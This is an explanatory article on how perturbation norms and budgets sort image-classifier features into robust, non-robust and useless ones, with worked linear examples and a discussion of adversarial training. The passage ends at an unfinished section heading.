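# Robust, non-robust and useless features in image classifiers, and how a perturbation budget separates them

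## What robust, non-robust and useless features are

In the study of image classifiers, a feature is any property of a picture that a program can measure and express as a number, such as how green the picture is, how furry the animal in it looks, or how closely it matches some faint, unnamed pattern of pixels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) sorted features by how well they predict what the picture shows. Robust features still predict it after an attacker has made the most damaging small change available. Non-robust features predict it on unchanged pictures, but an attacker can make them favor a wrong answer. Useless features don't predict it even on unchanged pictures. The researchers wanted to explain why changes too small to notice make otherwise accurate classifiers fail.

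### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". The picture is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a picture measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the ones before. Most of these steps are hard to put into words, but the last one is simple. The final layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. With only two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the sign of that sum is the prediction:

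$$C(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(b+\sum_{f} w_f\, f(x)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, each $f(x)$ is one of the numbers that enter the last layer, $w_f$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. The network's decision is a weighted sum of these numbers, however complicated the network is. Ilyas and colleagues take these numbers, the outputs of the second-to-last layer, as the features the network uses. With more than two classes, there is one sum per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest sum. The two-class definitions still apply if one considers a single class at a time.

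Formally, a feature is any function from pictures to real numbers, whether or not any network computes it. There is also no special reason to reserve the term for single units of a network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the pictures that most strongly activated individual units, then those that most strongly activated random combinations of units. The second collection looked as coherent as the first.

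### Adversarial examples, norms and budgets

Szegedy and colleagues also coined the term "adversarial example" for a picture altered, by a hardly visible amount, so that a classifier gets it wrong. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. Alterations averaging about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (fewer than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file) made AlexNet, an early large network for photographs, label assorted photographs "ostrich". The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none correctly after alterations of about 0.06 that were computed to make it fail.

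Studying such attacks requires a definition of which changes count as small. If $\delta$ is the change to a picture $x$, the altered picture is $x+\delta$. A norm measures the size of $\delta$, and the budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single colour value, regardless of how many values change. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

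*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 attack-resistant classifiers at the commonly used budgets, which for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. The l-infinity budget lets all 3,072 values in an image move by up to 8 steps out of 255, and a change that uses all of this has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. The l2 budget lets a single value move by half its range, about 16 times the l-infinity limit.

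The mathematics does not determine which norm is correct. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose l-infinity as a stand-in for how similar two pictures look to people, and left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to later research. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out that an attacker might also rotate or shift the picture, and that the right set of changes depends on the application.

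### Standard and adversarial training

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights, written together as $\theta$, to make a loss $L$ small; the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Standard training uses the pictures as they are. It minimises the average loss

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

where $y$ is the true label and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

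$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

Training alternates between two steps. First, for each picture, projected gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moving the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out. Then the weights are adjusted to lower the loss on these altered pictures. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several pictures and always ended near the same loss, which is good evidence, but not proof, that it does.

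The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier still gets right under attack at a stated norm and budget. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% in 2017. The most robust one in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% at 8/255, and 93.6% on unchanged pictures. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers that he compares at that budget are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unchanged pictures than standard classifiers of the same or a similar design.

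### Usefulness and robust usefulness

Ilyas and colleagues attach two numbers to every feature. The first, its usefulness, is the average product of the feature's value and the true label on unchanged pictures:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]$$

If $f$ tends to be positive on pictures of class +1 and negative on pictures of class −1, the product is mostly positive and so is the average. If the two go opposite ways, $-f$ is the useful feature. Robust usefulness is the same average, taken after an attacker has altered each picture within the budget so as to push the product as low as possible:

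$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest reachable value. At a budget of zero, robust usefulness equals usefulness. As the budget grows, the attacker has more changes to choose from, so robust usefulness can only fall or stay the same.

Features must be put on a common scale before they are compared, because doubling $f$ would otherwise double its usefulness without making it a better guide to the label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore shift and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data. Usefulness then lies between −1 and 1 and, when the two classes are equally common, equals the correlation between feature and label. Multiplying a feature by a positive factor never changes the sign of its usefulness or robust usefulness, so the scaling affects comparisons of how useful or robust features are, but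 not whether a feature counts as robust, non-robust or useless.

The classes follow from the two numbers:

- A feature is robust if it is useful and its robust usefulness is above zero.
- A feature is non-robust (in full, "useful, non-robust") if it is useful and its robust usefulness is below zero.
- A feature is useless if its usefulness is zero.

The distinction between robust and non-robust features comes from a small artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues built. Each "picture" is a list of numbers. The first number equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other numbers, say 10,000 of them, are each almost pure noise, with a shift of 0.03 towards the label. Each of these is nearly worthless alone, but their average agrees with the label more than 99% of the time, because averaging cancels the noise and keeps the shift. Suppose we add one more number that is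 pure noise, and an attacker may change every number by up to $\epsilon$ (an l-infinity budget). The definitions then give the following values.

| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at ε = 0.029 | at ε = 0.031 | at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Average of the 10,000 weak numbers | 0.95 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.95 |
| Pure noise | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

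On unchanged data, the average predicts the label better than the first number, the other useful feature. With a perturbation budget of 0.06, the average predicts the wrong label as reliably as it predicted the right one on unchanged data, while the first number is almost as reliable as before.

### Where the cut falls

The definition counts a feature as robust if its robust usefulness is above zero, however small the value. At $\epsilon = 0.029$, the average in the table has a robust usefulness of 0.03 and the first number has 0.87, so both are robust. Raising the budget by 0.002 makes the average non-robust.

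At $\epsilon = 0.03$ exactly, the average has a robust usefulness of zero and falls in neither class. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature robust if its robust usefulness is at least $\gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$, and non-robust if this fails for every $\gamma \ge 0$. A value of zero doesn't meet the first definition, and it doesn't meet the second because the condition holds at $\gamma = 0$. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) instead defines non-robust as useful but not robust, which makes the zero case non-robust. This matters little in practice, because no measurement will come out at exactly zero. Separating useful features from useless ones is a more practical problem, because in a finite sample of pictures even pure noise has some small correlation with the label. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) therefore requires only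 that the usefulness of useless features be approximately zero.

The cutoff for robust usefulness is zero because that is where a feature, attacked on its own, stops helping on average and starts to mislead. The choice of budget $\epsilon$ has no such justification. Each useful feature that an attacker can overturn has a critical budget at which its robust usefulness reaches zero (0.03 for the average, 0.9 for the first number), so whoever picks $\epsilon$ decides which of these features count as robust and which as non-robust.

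Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, points out another weakness in the definition. A useful, robust feature can be combined with a useless one that is very sensitive to small changes. The combination still predicts the label because of the first feature, but an attacker can overturn it through the second. The definition therefore counts it as a useful, non-robust feature, even though neither component is both predictive and fragile. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formal definition allows such combinations, and they leave a better definition to future work. They reply, however, that their experiments with rebuilt training sets rule out these combinations as the explanation of their findings.

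### Useless features and spurious features

A feature's usefulness is an average over a particular collection of pictures, so it can differ in another collection. Bell and Wang (2024) retell a well-known example in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. People mostly photograph cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier trained on ordinary photographs learns to rely on the background colour and mistakes a cow on sand for a camel.

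The greenness of the background is a useful feature in the ordinary photographs, and very likely robust at 8/255 too, because turning a meadow the colour of sand takes far more than 8 steps per colour value. If someone photographed both animals in front of every kind of background equally often, greenness would have no correlation with the label in that second collection, and the feature would be useless there. Such a feature is called spurious because it predicts the label in the data at hand but not where the classifier will be used.

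Spurious features can make a classifier harder to attack. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tinted most pictures in five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and most pictures in the other five slightly green, and varied how consistently the tint matched the class. They tested on pictures tinted by the same rule. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint became more reliable, by up to four times as much as accuracy on unattacked pictures. They call the example contrived, but it shows that a spurious feature can be robust. Whether adversarial training makes a classifier rely more on spurious features is a separate, empirical question. Moayeri and colleagues found that it often does, but Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which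 l-infinity changes to the training data have the opposite effect.

Papers use "spurious" for both non-robust and useless features. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) treats it as a synonym for "non-robust", whereas *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) uses it for noise independent of the label, a useless feature that a network may still memorise from its training images. Bell and Wang found four meanings in machine-learning papers: a correlation may count as spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a person would not use it, or because using it does harm. Of these, failure on new data is the meaning that is clearly distinct from robust, non-robust and useless.

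### Robust does not mean visible

Linking robustness to human perception is an interpretation, because the formulas for robust and non-robust features contain a norm and a budget but no human observer. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", and many later writers picture robust features as the visible ones, such as ears and wheels. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) more carefully describes the noise-like look of non-robust features as a side-effect of their brittleness.

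We can infer that a brittle feature is invisible to people only to the extent that the norm matches human sight. Suppose pictures of one class carry an even tint of 6 steps and pictures of the other class carry the opposite tint. A person comparing two such pictures side by side may well see the difference, yet an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps can reverse the tint's direction, so the tint is a non-robust feature at 8/255. Experiments with human observers are needed to determine how closely robust features match what people see.

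The definitions do not settle whether useful features fall into two distinct kinds. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used test data built to make the two kinds easy to tell apart, with a high signal amplitude for robust features and a low one for non-robust features. Amplitude varies by degree, so the gap between them was a design choice. Among all possible functions there is no such gap, because gradually blending a robust feature with a non-robust one takes robust usefulness through every value in between. Whether there is a gap among the features that classifiers actually learn from photographs is an open question. Their critical budgets might form two groups so far apart that any reasonable cutoff would sort them the same way. If the budgets are instead spread evenly, the classes reflect only the chosen norm and perturbation budget.

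## How the norm and the budget classify linear features

Finding a feature's robust usefulness usually requires searching for the worst change within the budget, and the search may miss it. A linear feature multiplies each colour value of a picture by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It needs no search, because Goh derived a short formula for how an attacker can change such a sum. One can use the formula to calculate which linear features are robust at a given norm and budget, and what happens when a classifier adds several of them together.

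### The formula

Let $a$ be the list of weights, so that the feature's raw value is $a\cdot x=\sum_i a_i x_i$. Measure each colour value from its average over the data, and let $\sigma_a$ be the standard deviation of the sum. On the common scale, the feature is then

$$f(x)=\frac{a\cdot x}{\sigma_a}$$

An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the picture turns $a\cdot x$ into $a\cdot x+a\cdot\delta$. The attack contributes $a\cdot\delta$ regardless of what the picture shows, so robust usefulness splits into two parts:

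$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]+\frac{1}{\sigma_a}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,(a\cdot\delta)\Big]$$

The label makes no difference to the last term. It can only reverse the sign of $a\cdot\delta$, and an attacker who may add $\delta$ may also add $-\delta$. All that matters is how far a change of size $\epsilon$ can move the sum, and that is $\epsilon$ times as far as a change of size 1 can move it. Mathematicians call the distance for a change of size 1 the dual norm of $a$:

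$$\|a\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} a\cdot\delta$$

Goh's formula follows:

$$\text{robust usefulness}=\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\sigma_a}$$

The robust usefulness of a linear feature falls in a straight line as the budget grows. The slope depends on the weights, the norm and the spread of the data, but not on how well the feature predicts the label. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) draws a similar distinction for neural networks, and notes that low accuracy under attack can come from features that are fragile or from features that were never very useful.

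The definition of the dual norm works for any norm, and *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) uses it in that generality. For the three usual norms, it comes out as follows:

- Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker may move every colour value by $\epsilon$. The best attack moves each one in the direction that hurts, so that all the effects add up. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the l1 norm of $a$.
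- Under an l2 budget, the best attack changes each colour value in proportion to its weight. The dual norm is the Euclidean length of $a$, so l2 is its own dual.
- Under an l1 budget, a unit of change costs the same wherever the attacker spends it. The best attack spends everything on the colour value with the largest weight, and the dual norm is that largest absolute weight, the l-infinity norm of $a$.

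The formula lets the attacker push colour values outside the range an image file can store, but real attacks must stay inside it, so the true robust usefulness may be somewhat higher. For a nonlinear feature, such as one from a network, the formula is only an approximation for small budgets, with the feature's gradient (its sensitivity to each colour value at a particular picture) replacing $a$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, derives the best small attack on a classifier's loss in the same way.

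### The critical budget

Setting the robust usefulness to zero and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the critical budget of a useful linear feature:

$$\epsilon_{\text{crit}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[y\,(a\cdot x)\big]}{\|a\|_*}$$

The standard deviation has cancelled, so only the weights, the norm and the average product with the label matter.

No choice of weights gives a critical budget above $\|m\|$, where $m=\mathbb{E}[y\,x]$. This is because the numerator is $a\cdot m$, which is at most $\|m\|\,\|a\|_*$ by the definition of the dual norm. When the two classes are equally common, $m$ is half the difference between the average picture of class +1 and the average picture of class −1, so the limit is half the distance between these averages in the attacker's norm. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already derived a related limit in l2, showing that if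 the class averages lie close together, any linear classifier that makes few errors is easy to attack.

### Three features under three norms

This example uses artificial pictures in two equally common classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each pixel is a single number with independent noise of variance 1. Feature A is one pixel with mean $0.5y$. Feature B is the sum of 100 other pixels, each with mean $0.05y$. Feature C is a pixel with mean 0 in both classes.

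A and B are equally useful. For A, the average product of the raw value and the label is 0.5. The raw value has a variance of 1.25, with 1 from the noise and 0.25 from the difference between the classes, so A's usefulness is $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}=0.447$. For B, the average product is 5 and the variance is 100 plus 25, so the usefulness is $5/\sqrt{125}=0.447$.

A has only one nonzero weight, and its dual norm is 1 under every norm. B has 100 weights of 1, so its dual norm is 100 for an l-infinity budget, 10 for an l2 budget and 1 for an l1 budget. Dividing 0.5 by A's dual norm and 5 by B's gives their critical budgets.

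| Feature | Usefulness | Critical budget, l-infinity | Critical budget, l2 | Critical budget, l1 | Robust usefulness at l-infinity 0.1 | Robust usefulness at l1 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one pixel | 0.447 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.358 | −0.447 |
| B: sum of 100 pixels | 0.447 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.447 | 0.358 |
| C: noise pixel | 0 | none | none | none | −0.100 | −1.000 |

Under the l-infinity norm, A withstands ten times the budget that B does. Under l1, B withstands ten times the budget that A does, and under l2 they tie. An l-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so an attacker can change all 100 of B's pixels by the full amount. An l1 budget limits the total change, so the attacker has to divide it among the pixels. At an l-infinity budget of 0.1, A is robust and B is non-robust, and at an l1 budget of 1 the classification is reversed, even though the images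 and features are the same.

C is useless under every norm, since usefulness refers only to unchanged pictures.

The same arithmetic applies to the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. If a linear feature spreads its weight evenly over $k$ of the 3,072 colour values, its critical budget in l2 is $\sqrt{k}$ times its critical budget in l-infinity. The usual l2 budget of 0.5 is about 16 times the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, so it is stricter for features that cover fewer than about 254 colour values and more lenient for features that cover more. For example, a feature that uses a single colour value and has a critical budget of 0.3 in both norms is robust at 8/255 in l-infinity but non-robust at 0.5 in l2. A feature spread evenly over all 3,072 values with a critical budget of 0.02 in l-infinity has a critical budget of 1.1 in l2, which makes it non-robust under the l-infinity budget and robust under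 the l2 budget.

Whether features that use few pixels are safer also depends on the norm. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares ordinary principal components, the patterns along which pictures vary most, with sparse ones that put weight on only some of the pixels. For linear classifiers built on these patterns, lower dual norms enlarge the radius within which provably no attack changes the prediction. The sparse patterns had an advantage, which persisted in experiments with a small non-linear network on top of them. For an l-infinity attacker, the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights, and among patterns of equal Euclidean length, this sum is smaller for those that concentrate their weight on fewer pixels. But concentration also raises the maximum weight, which is the dual norm for an l1 attacker, so it is a disadvantage there.

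### When no feature is robust to both attacks

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used this reversal to prove a theorem about classifiers. They worked with the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which each input has a reliable first number and 10,000 weak ones. The first number has a critical budget of 0.9 in every norm, whereas the average of the weak numbers has a critical budget of 0.03 in l-infinity, 3 in l2 and 300 in l1. A classifier could therefore resist l-infinity attacks by using the first number, or l1 attacks by using the weak ones.

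Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier, linear or not, can have an error rate below one half when averaged across two attacks, an l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.06 and an l1 attack with a budget of 2. A classifier that always answers +1 already achieves one half. The bound holds because the two attacks can make the classes indistinguishable. In a picture of class +1, the l-infinity attacker shifts every weak number down by 0.06, so that the weak numbers look like those of class −1. In a picture of class −1, the l1 attacker flips the sign of the first number, so that it looks like that of class +1. The attacked pictures then have the same statistical distribution, so any rule that labels one of them correctly mislabels the other.

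An attacker might also use part of an l-infinity budget and part of an l1 budget on the same picture. This gives no advantage against a linear feature. If the shares add up to 100%, the damage is a weighted average of what each full budget could do alone, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Tramèr and Boneh prove the corresponding statement for linear classifiers and show that it fails when the attacker combines l-infinity changes with rotations and shifts of the picture.

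The formula does not cover rotations and shifts, because no norm of $\delta$ describes them well. Moving a picture by one pixel can change many colour values by large amounts. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the numbers of a slightly modified version of the task in a grid and let the attacker move the first number to other positions, 49 of them if the picture can move by up to three pixels in each direction. A classifier that relies on the first number then cannot locate it. A classifier that ignores all of those positions has to rely on the weak numbers, which an l-infinity attacker can overturn. As the number of positions grows, the lowest possible average error rate across the two attacks approaches one half.

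Even within a single family of norms, the same change can use more of the budget at one pixel than at another. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack by a matrix $\Sigma_v$ that sets how much of the budget a move in each direction uses. The dual norm then becomes $\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_v\,a}$, and the l2 norm is the special case in which moves of the same size use the same amount in every direction. In l2, A and B have equal critical budgets. If moving B's pixels uses half as much of the budget as moving A's pixel by the same amount, B's critical budget is half of A's.

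### Trucks and frogs

Goh applied the formula to the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, with an l2 attacker. He used the singular vectors of the data as features. These are pixel patterns of length 1 that are uncorrelated with one another across the pictures. The first patterns capture the most variation between pictures, and the last capture very little.

He plotted each pattern's usefulness against its robustness, both on logarithmic scales. Robustness here is $\sigma_a/\|a\|$, the inverse of the slope in the formula. Since the patterns have length 1, it equals the standard deviation of the pictures along the pattern. The critical budget in l2 is usefulness multiplied by robustness, so on logarithmic scales all patterns with the same critical budget lie on a diagonal line. The chosen budget determines which diagonal line separates the robust patterns from the non-robust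 ones.

Goh found that high-frequency patterns, which consist of fine detail, were both less useful and less robust than the others. A faint pattern with a tiny positive usefulness still counts as non-robust once the perturbation budget exceeds its critical budget, but it can't help a classifier much on its own. The very useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind were "conspicuously absent" from the plot, so Goh built some.

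Goh's first method pools weak features, like the averaged weak numbers in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. He discarded every pattern above a threshold of robustness and added up the rest, reversing the sign of those that correlated negatively with the label. Suppose 100 patterns remain, each with a usefulness of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each has a critical budget of 0.005. In the sum, the average product with the label grows a hundredfold, to 0.5, but the standard deviation grows only tenfold, to 1, so the usefulness is 0.5. The sum has a length of 10, so its critical budget is 0.05. A single pattern with the same usefulness and standard deviation has a critical budget of 0.5, ten times as much.

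Goh's pool is fragile for a different reason than feature B, which withstands as large a budget as A in l2 although it is spread over 100 pixels. The pool is fragile in l2 because the pictures vary so little along its patterns that a small change there is large by comparison. A single pixel can be fragile for the same reason. If a pixel has mean $0.05y$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its usefulness is 0.447, like A's, but its critical budget is 0.05 in every norm.

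Ilyas and colleagues analyse this kind of fragility in a model where the images of each class form a Gaussian cloud. The most accurate classifier for such data measures a change relative to the noise in its direction, whereas an l2 budget limits the change's plain length. They attribute the classifier's vulnerability to this mismatch. For a fixed total amount of noise, an attacker with an l2 budget does the least damage when the noise is equal in all directions. If the data consist of only A and the low-noise pixel, the most accurate classifier gives the low-noise pixel ten times A's weight, and the resulting sum has an l2 critical budget of just under 0.1.

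Useful but fragile features also appear among nonlinear features, without any deliberate pooling. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) studied extremely wide networks, whose predictions after training with small steps follow a known formula based on similarities between pictures. They split that formula into a sum of functions, one for each eigenvector of the table of similarities among the training pictures, and treated each function as a feature. For cars and planes in CIFAR-10, they plotted the first 100 features of two kinds of network and found that many were useful but not robust. These features looked random to human observers. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust.

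The two plots are not directly comparable, because Tsilivis and Kempe used l-infinity attacks and measured usefulness and robustness by how often the feature's sign matched the label rather than by correlation. Their result still shows that the gap in Goh's plot depends on which features he plotted and how he measured them, and is not a general property of photographs.

Goh's second method is to mix a robust, useful feature with a sensitive, useless one. For example, the useful pattern might have a usefulness of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 and an l2 critical budget of 0.5. The pictures hardly vary along the useless pattern, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. The mixture gives the useful pattern a weight of 0.1 and the useless one a weight of 0.9. On unchanged pictures, the useless pattern contributes almost nothing, and the mixture has a usefulness of 0.498. But an attacker can push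 along the useless pattern, which carries most of the weight, so the critical budget drops to 0.055.

The formal definition puts the mixture and the pool in the same class, although only the pool consists of patterns that are both predictive and fragile.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, argue that mixtures can't account for their experimental results. They had trained classifiers on pictures that each carried a small attack and a new, wrong label chosen by a fixed rule, and the classifiers did well on ordinary test pictures. If the attacked features had been mixtures, the attack would have reversed only the useless part. The robust part would still have indicated the old class, so the classifiers would have learned to associate it with the wrong label and failed on the test pictures.

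This is a good argument that the attacks changed some features that really were predictive. It doesn't show that networks contain no mixtures, and it doesn't change the definition.

### Adding features together

A more general difficulty is that two non-robust mixtures of pixels can add up to a robust feature. Let $x_1$ be a pixel with mean $0.5y$ and $z$ a useless pixel with mean 0, both with independent noise of variance 1. The features $x_1+3z$ and $x_1-3z$ each have a length of $\sqrt{10}$, so each has an l2 critical budget of $0.5/\sqrt{10}=0.158$. Their sum is $2x_1$, because $z$ cancels, and its critical budget is 0.5. At a budget of 0.3, the two features each have a robust usefulness of −0.14, while their sum has a robust usefulness of 0.18.

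The attacker can overturn $x_1+3z$ by pushing $z$ in one direction and $x_1-3z$ by pushing it in the other, but can't do both to the same image. Robust usefulness is measured with a separate attack designed for each feature, whereas a classifier faces one attack on all its features at once.

A network whose last layer receives $x_1+3z$ and $x_1-3z$ and weights them equally gives the same answer for every picture, attacked or not, as a network whose last layer receives only $x_1$. Yet at a budget of 0.3, both features of the first network are non-robust and the only feature of the second is robust. A count of the robust and non-robust features in a last layer can therefore depend on how the network divides up its calculation. The critical budget of the final sum, by contrast, is the same for both networks.

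Two non-robust features can combine into a robust one even when no useless part cancels out. In l2, A and B both have a critical budget of 0.5, so both are non-robust at a budget of 0.6. The combination $A+B/10$ is robust at that budget because its critical budget is 0.71. To overturn it, the attacker must split the budget between A's pixel and B's pixels. No combination has a larger critical budget in l2, because 0.71 is half the distance between the average pictures of the two classes.

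Several researchers suspect that real networks mix their features in a similar way. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by letting them share directions, so a single unit responds to several unrelated things. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this sharing is at least part of the cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledges that nobody has yet altered superposition directly in a real network to measure the effect on robustness. In a small artificial model, *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) found that features with one meaning gave lower accuracy on clean data than features that mix several, but higher accuracy under random noise, which is a much milder test than an attack.

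Adding robust features with positive weights always produces a robust feature. An attacker who must use one perturbation against the whole sum can't do more damage than separate attackers who each choose the worst perturbation for one part. Since each part keeps positive usefulness against its own attacker, the sum keeps it against the single attacker. This argument doesn't use linearity, so it applies to every feature under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, at any norm and budget.

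Keeping only a network's robust features doesn't necessarily produce a robust classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe tried this with the features of their wide networks and found that, in general, they could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness. This is consistent with the rule, since positive robust usefulness is only an average and doesn't guarantee that a classifier labels most attacked pictures correctly. They also use a weaker definition, under which a feature counts as robust if an attacker can't reduce its accuracy to zero. A feature that is right on one attacked picture in ten would qualify, and a sum of such features can be wrong on every picture.

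## What training against a budget does to each feature

Standard training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the label, including non-robust features, which an attacker can easily overturn. Adversarial training could remove non-robust features or only lower their weight. In linear classifiers, the outcome depends largely on the norm used to measure the perturbation. For neural networks, researchers have proofs only for small models on artificial data, where adversarial training stops non-robust features from growing but does not erase them.

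### The penalty in the worst-case loss

A linear classifier with weights $w$ predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. Its margin is $y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The usual losses depend only on the margin and never rise as it grows.

As with a single linear feature, an attacker with a budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by $\epsilon$ times the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ and no more. The worst-case loss therefore has an exact formula:

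$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=\ell\big(y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

For a linear classifier, adversarial training is equivalent to standard training with the same amount subtracted from every margin, so it needs no search for attacks. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a general version that also covers regression. The same form, with an l2 penalty, appears in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), which studies simplified transformers that infer a classifier from labelled examples in their input.

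The subtracted amount grows with the weights, so it discourages large ones. Unlike a penalty added at the end, it sits inside the loss. The hinge loss, for example, is zero for margins of at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. A picture that still has a margin of at least 1 after the subtraction adds nothing to the loss, however large the weights are.

### Which weights fall to zero

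The simplest loss is the negative of the margin, which Ilyas and colleagues use to illustrate training. Its average on unchanged pictures is $-w\cdot m$, where $m=\mathbb{E}[y\,x]$ is again half the difference between the two class averages when the classes are equally common. Adversarial training then maximises

$$w\cdot m-\epsilon\|w\|_*$$

Doubling the weights doubles this expression, so we limit their size by requiring $w$ to have a Euclidean length of at most 1.

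The expression equals the lowest value of $w\cdot(m-\delta)$ that an attacker can reach within the budget. The best $w$ therefore points along $m-\delta^*$, where $\delta^*$ is the change within the budget that leaves as little of $m$ as possible, measured by Euclidean length. The weights are proportional to what remains of $m$, and each norm leaves something different:

- An l-infinity budget takes up to $\epsilon$ off every entry of $m$. The weights are proportional to $\max(|m_i|-\epsilon,\,0)$, with the sign of $m_i$.
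- An l2 budget shortens $m$ without changing its direction, so the weights keep their proportions.
- An l1 budget comes off the largest entries, which it levels down.

For three colour values with means of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Budget | What remains of the means | Weights, scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.51, 0.09 |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.89, 0.45, 0 |
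| l-infinity, 0.3 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| l2, 0.3 | 0.24, 0.15, 0.02 | 0.85, 0.51, 0.09 |
| l1, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.14 |

A single colour value has a critical budget of $|m_i|$ in every norm. With an l-infinity attacker, training drops exactly those values whose critical budget is no larger than $\epsilon$. With an l2 budget of 0.3, the third value is still non-robust, since its critical budget is 0.05, but training doesn't lower its weight. Training against an l2 attacker drops nothing until the budget reaches the length of $m$, 0.585, and then every weight falls to zero at once. An l1 budget of 0.3 raises the weight of the third value.

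With an l-infinity budget, a weight $w_i$, however small, lowers every margin by $\epsilon|w_i|$ and raises the average margin by at most $|m_i||w_i|$, so it helps only if $|m_i|$ is larger than $\epsilon$. With an l2 budget, adding a tiny weight to a classifier that already has other weights hardly changes the length of $w$, so it barely lowers the margins, and almost any predictive feature is worth including.

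The l-infinity rule applies to single colour values, and features that share pixels may not follow it. The mixtures $x_1+3z$ and $x_1-3z$, which combine a useful pixel with a useless one, each have an l-infinity critical budget of 0.125. Both are non-robust at a budget of 0.2, but training keeps them and weights them equally because $z$ cancels in their sum, leaving only the robust pixel $x_1$.

### Lasso and ridge regression

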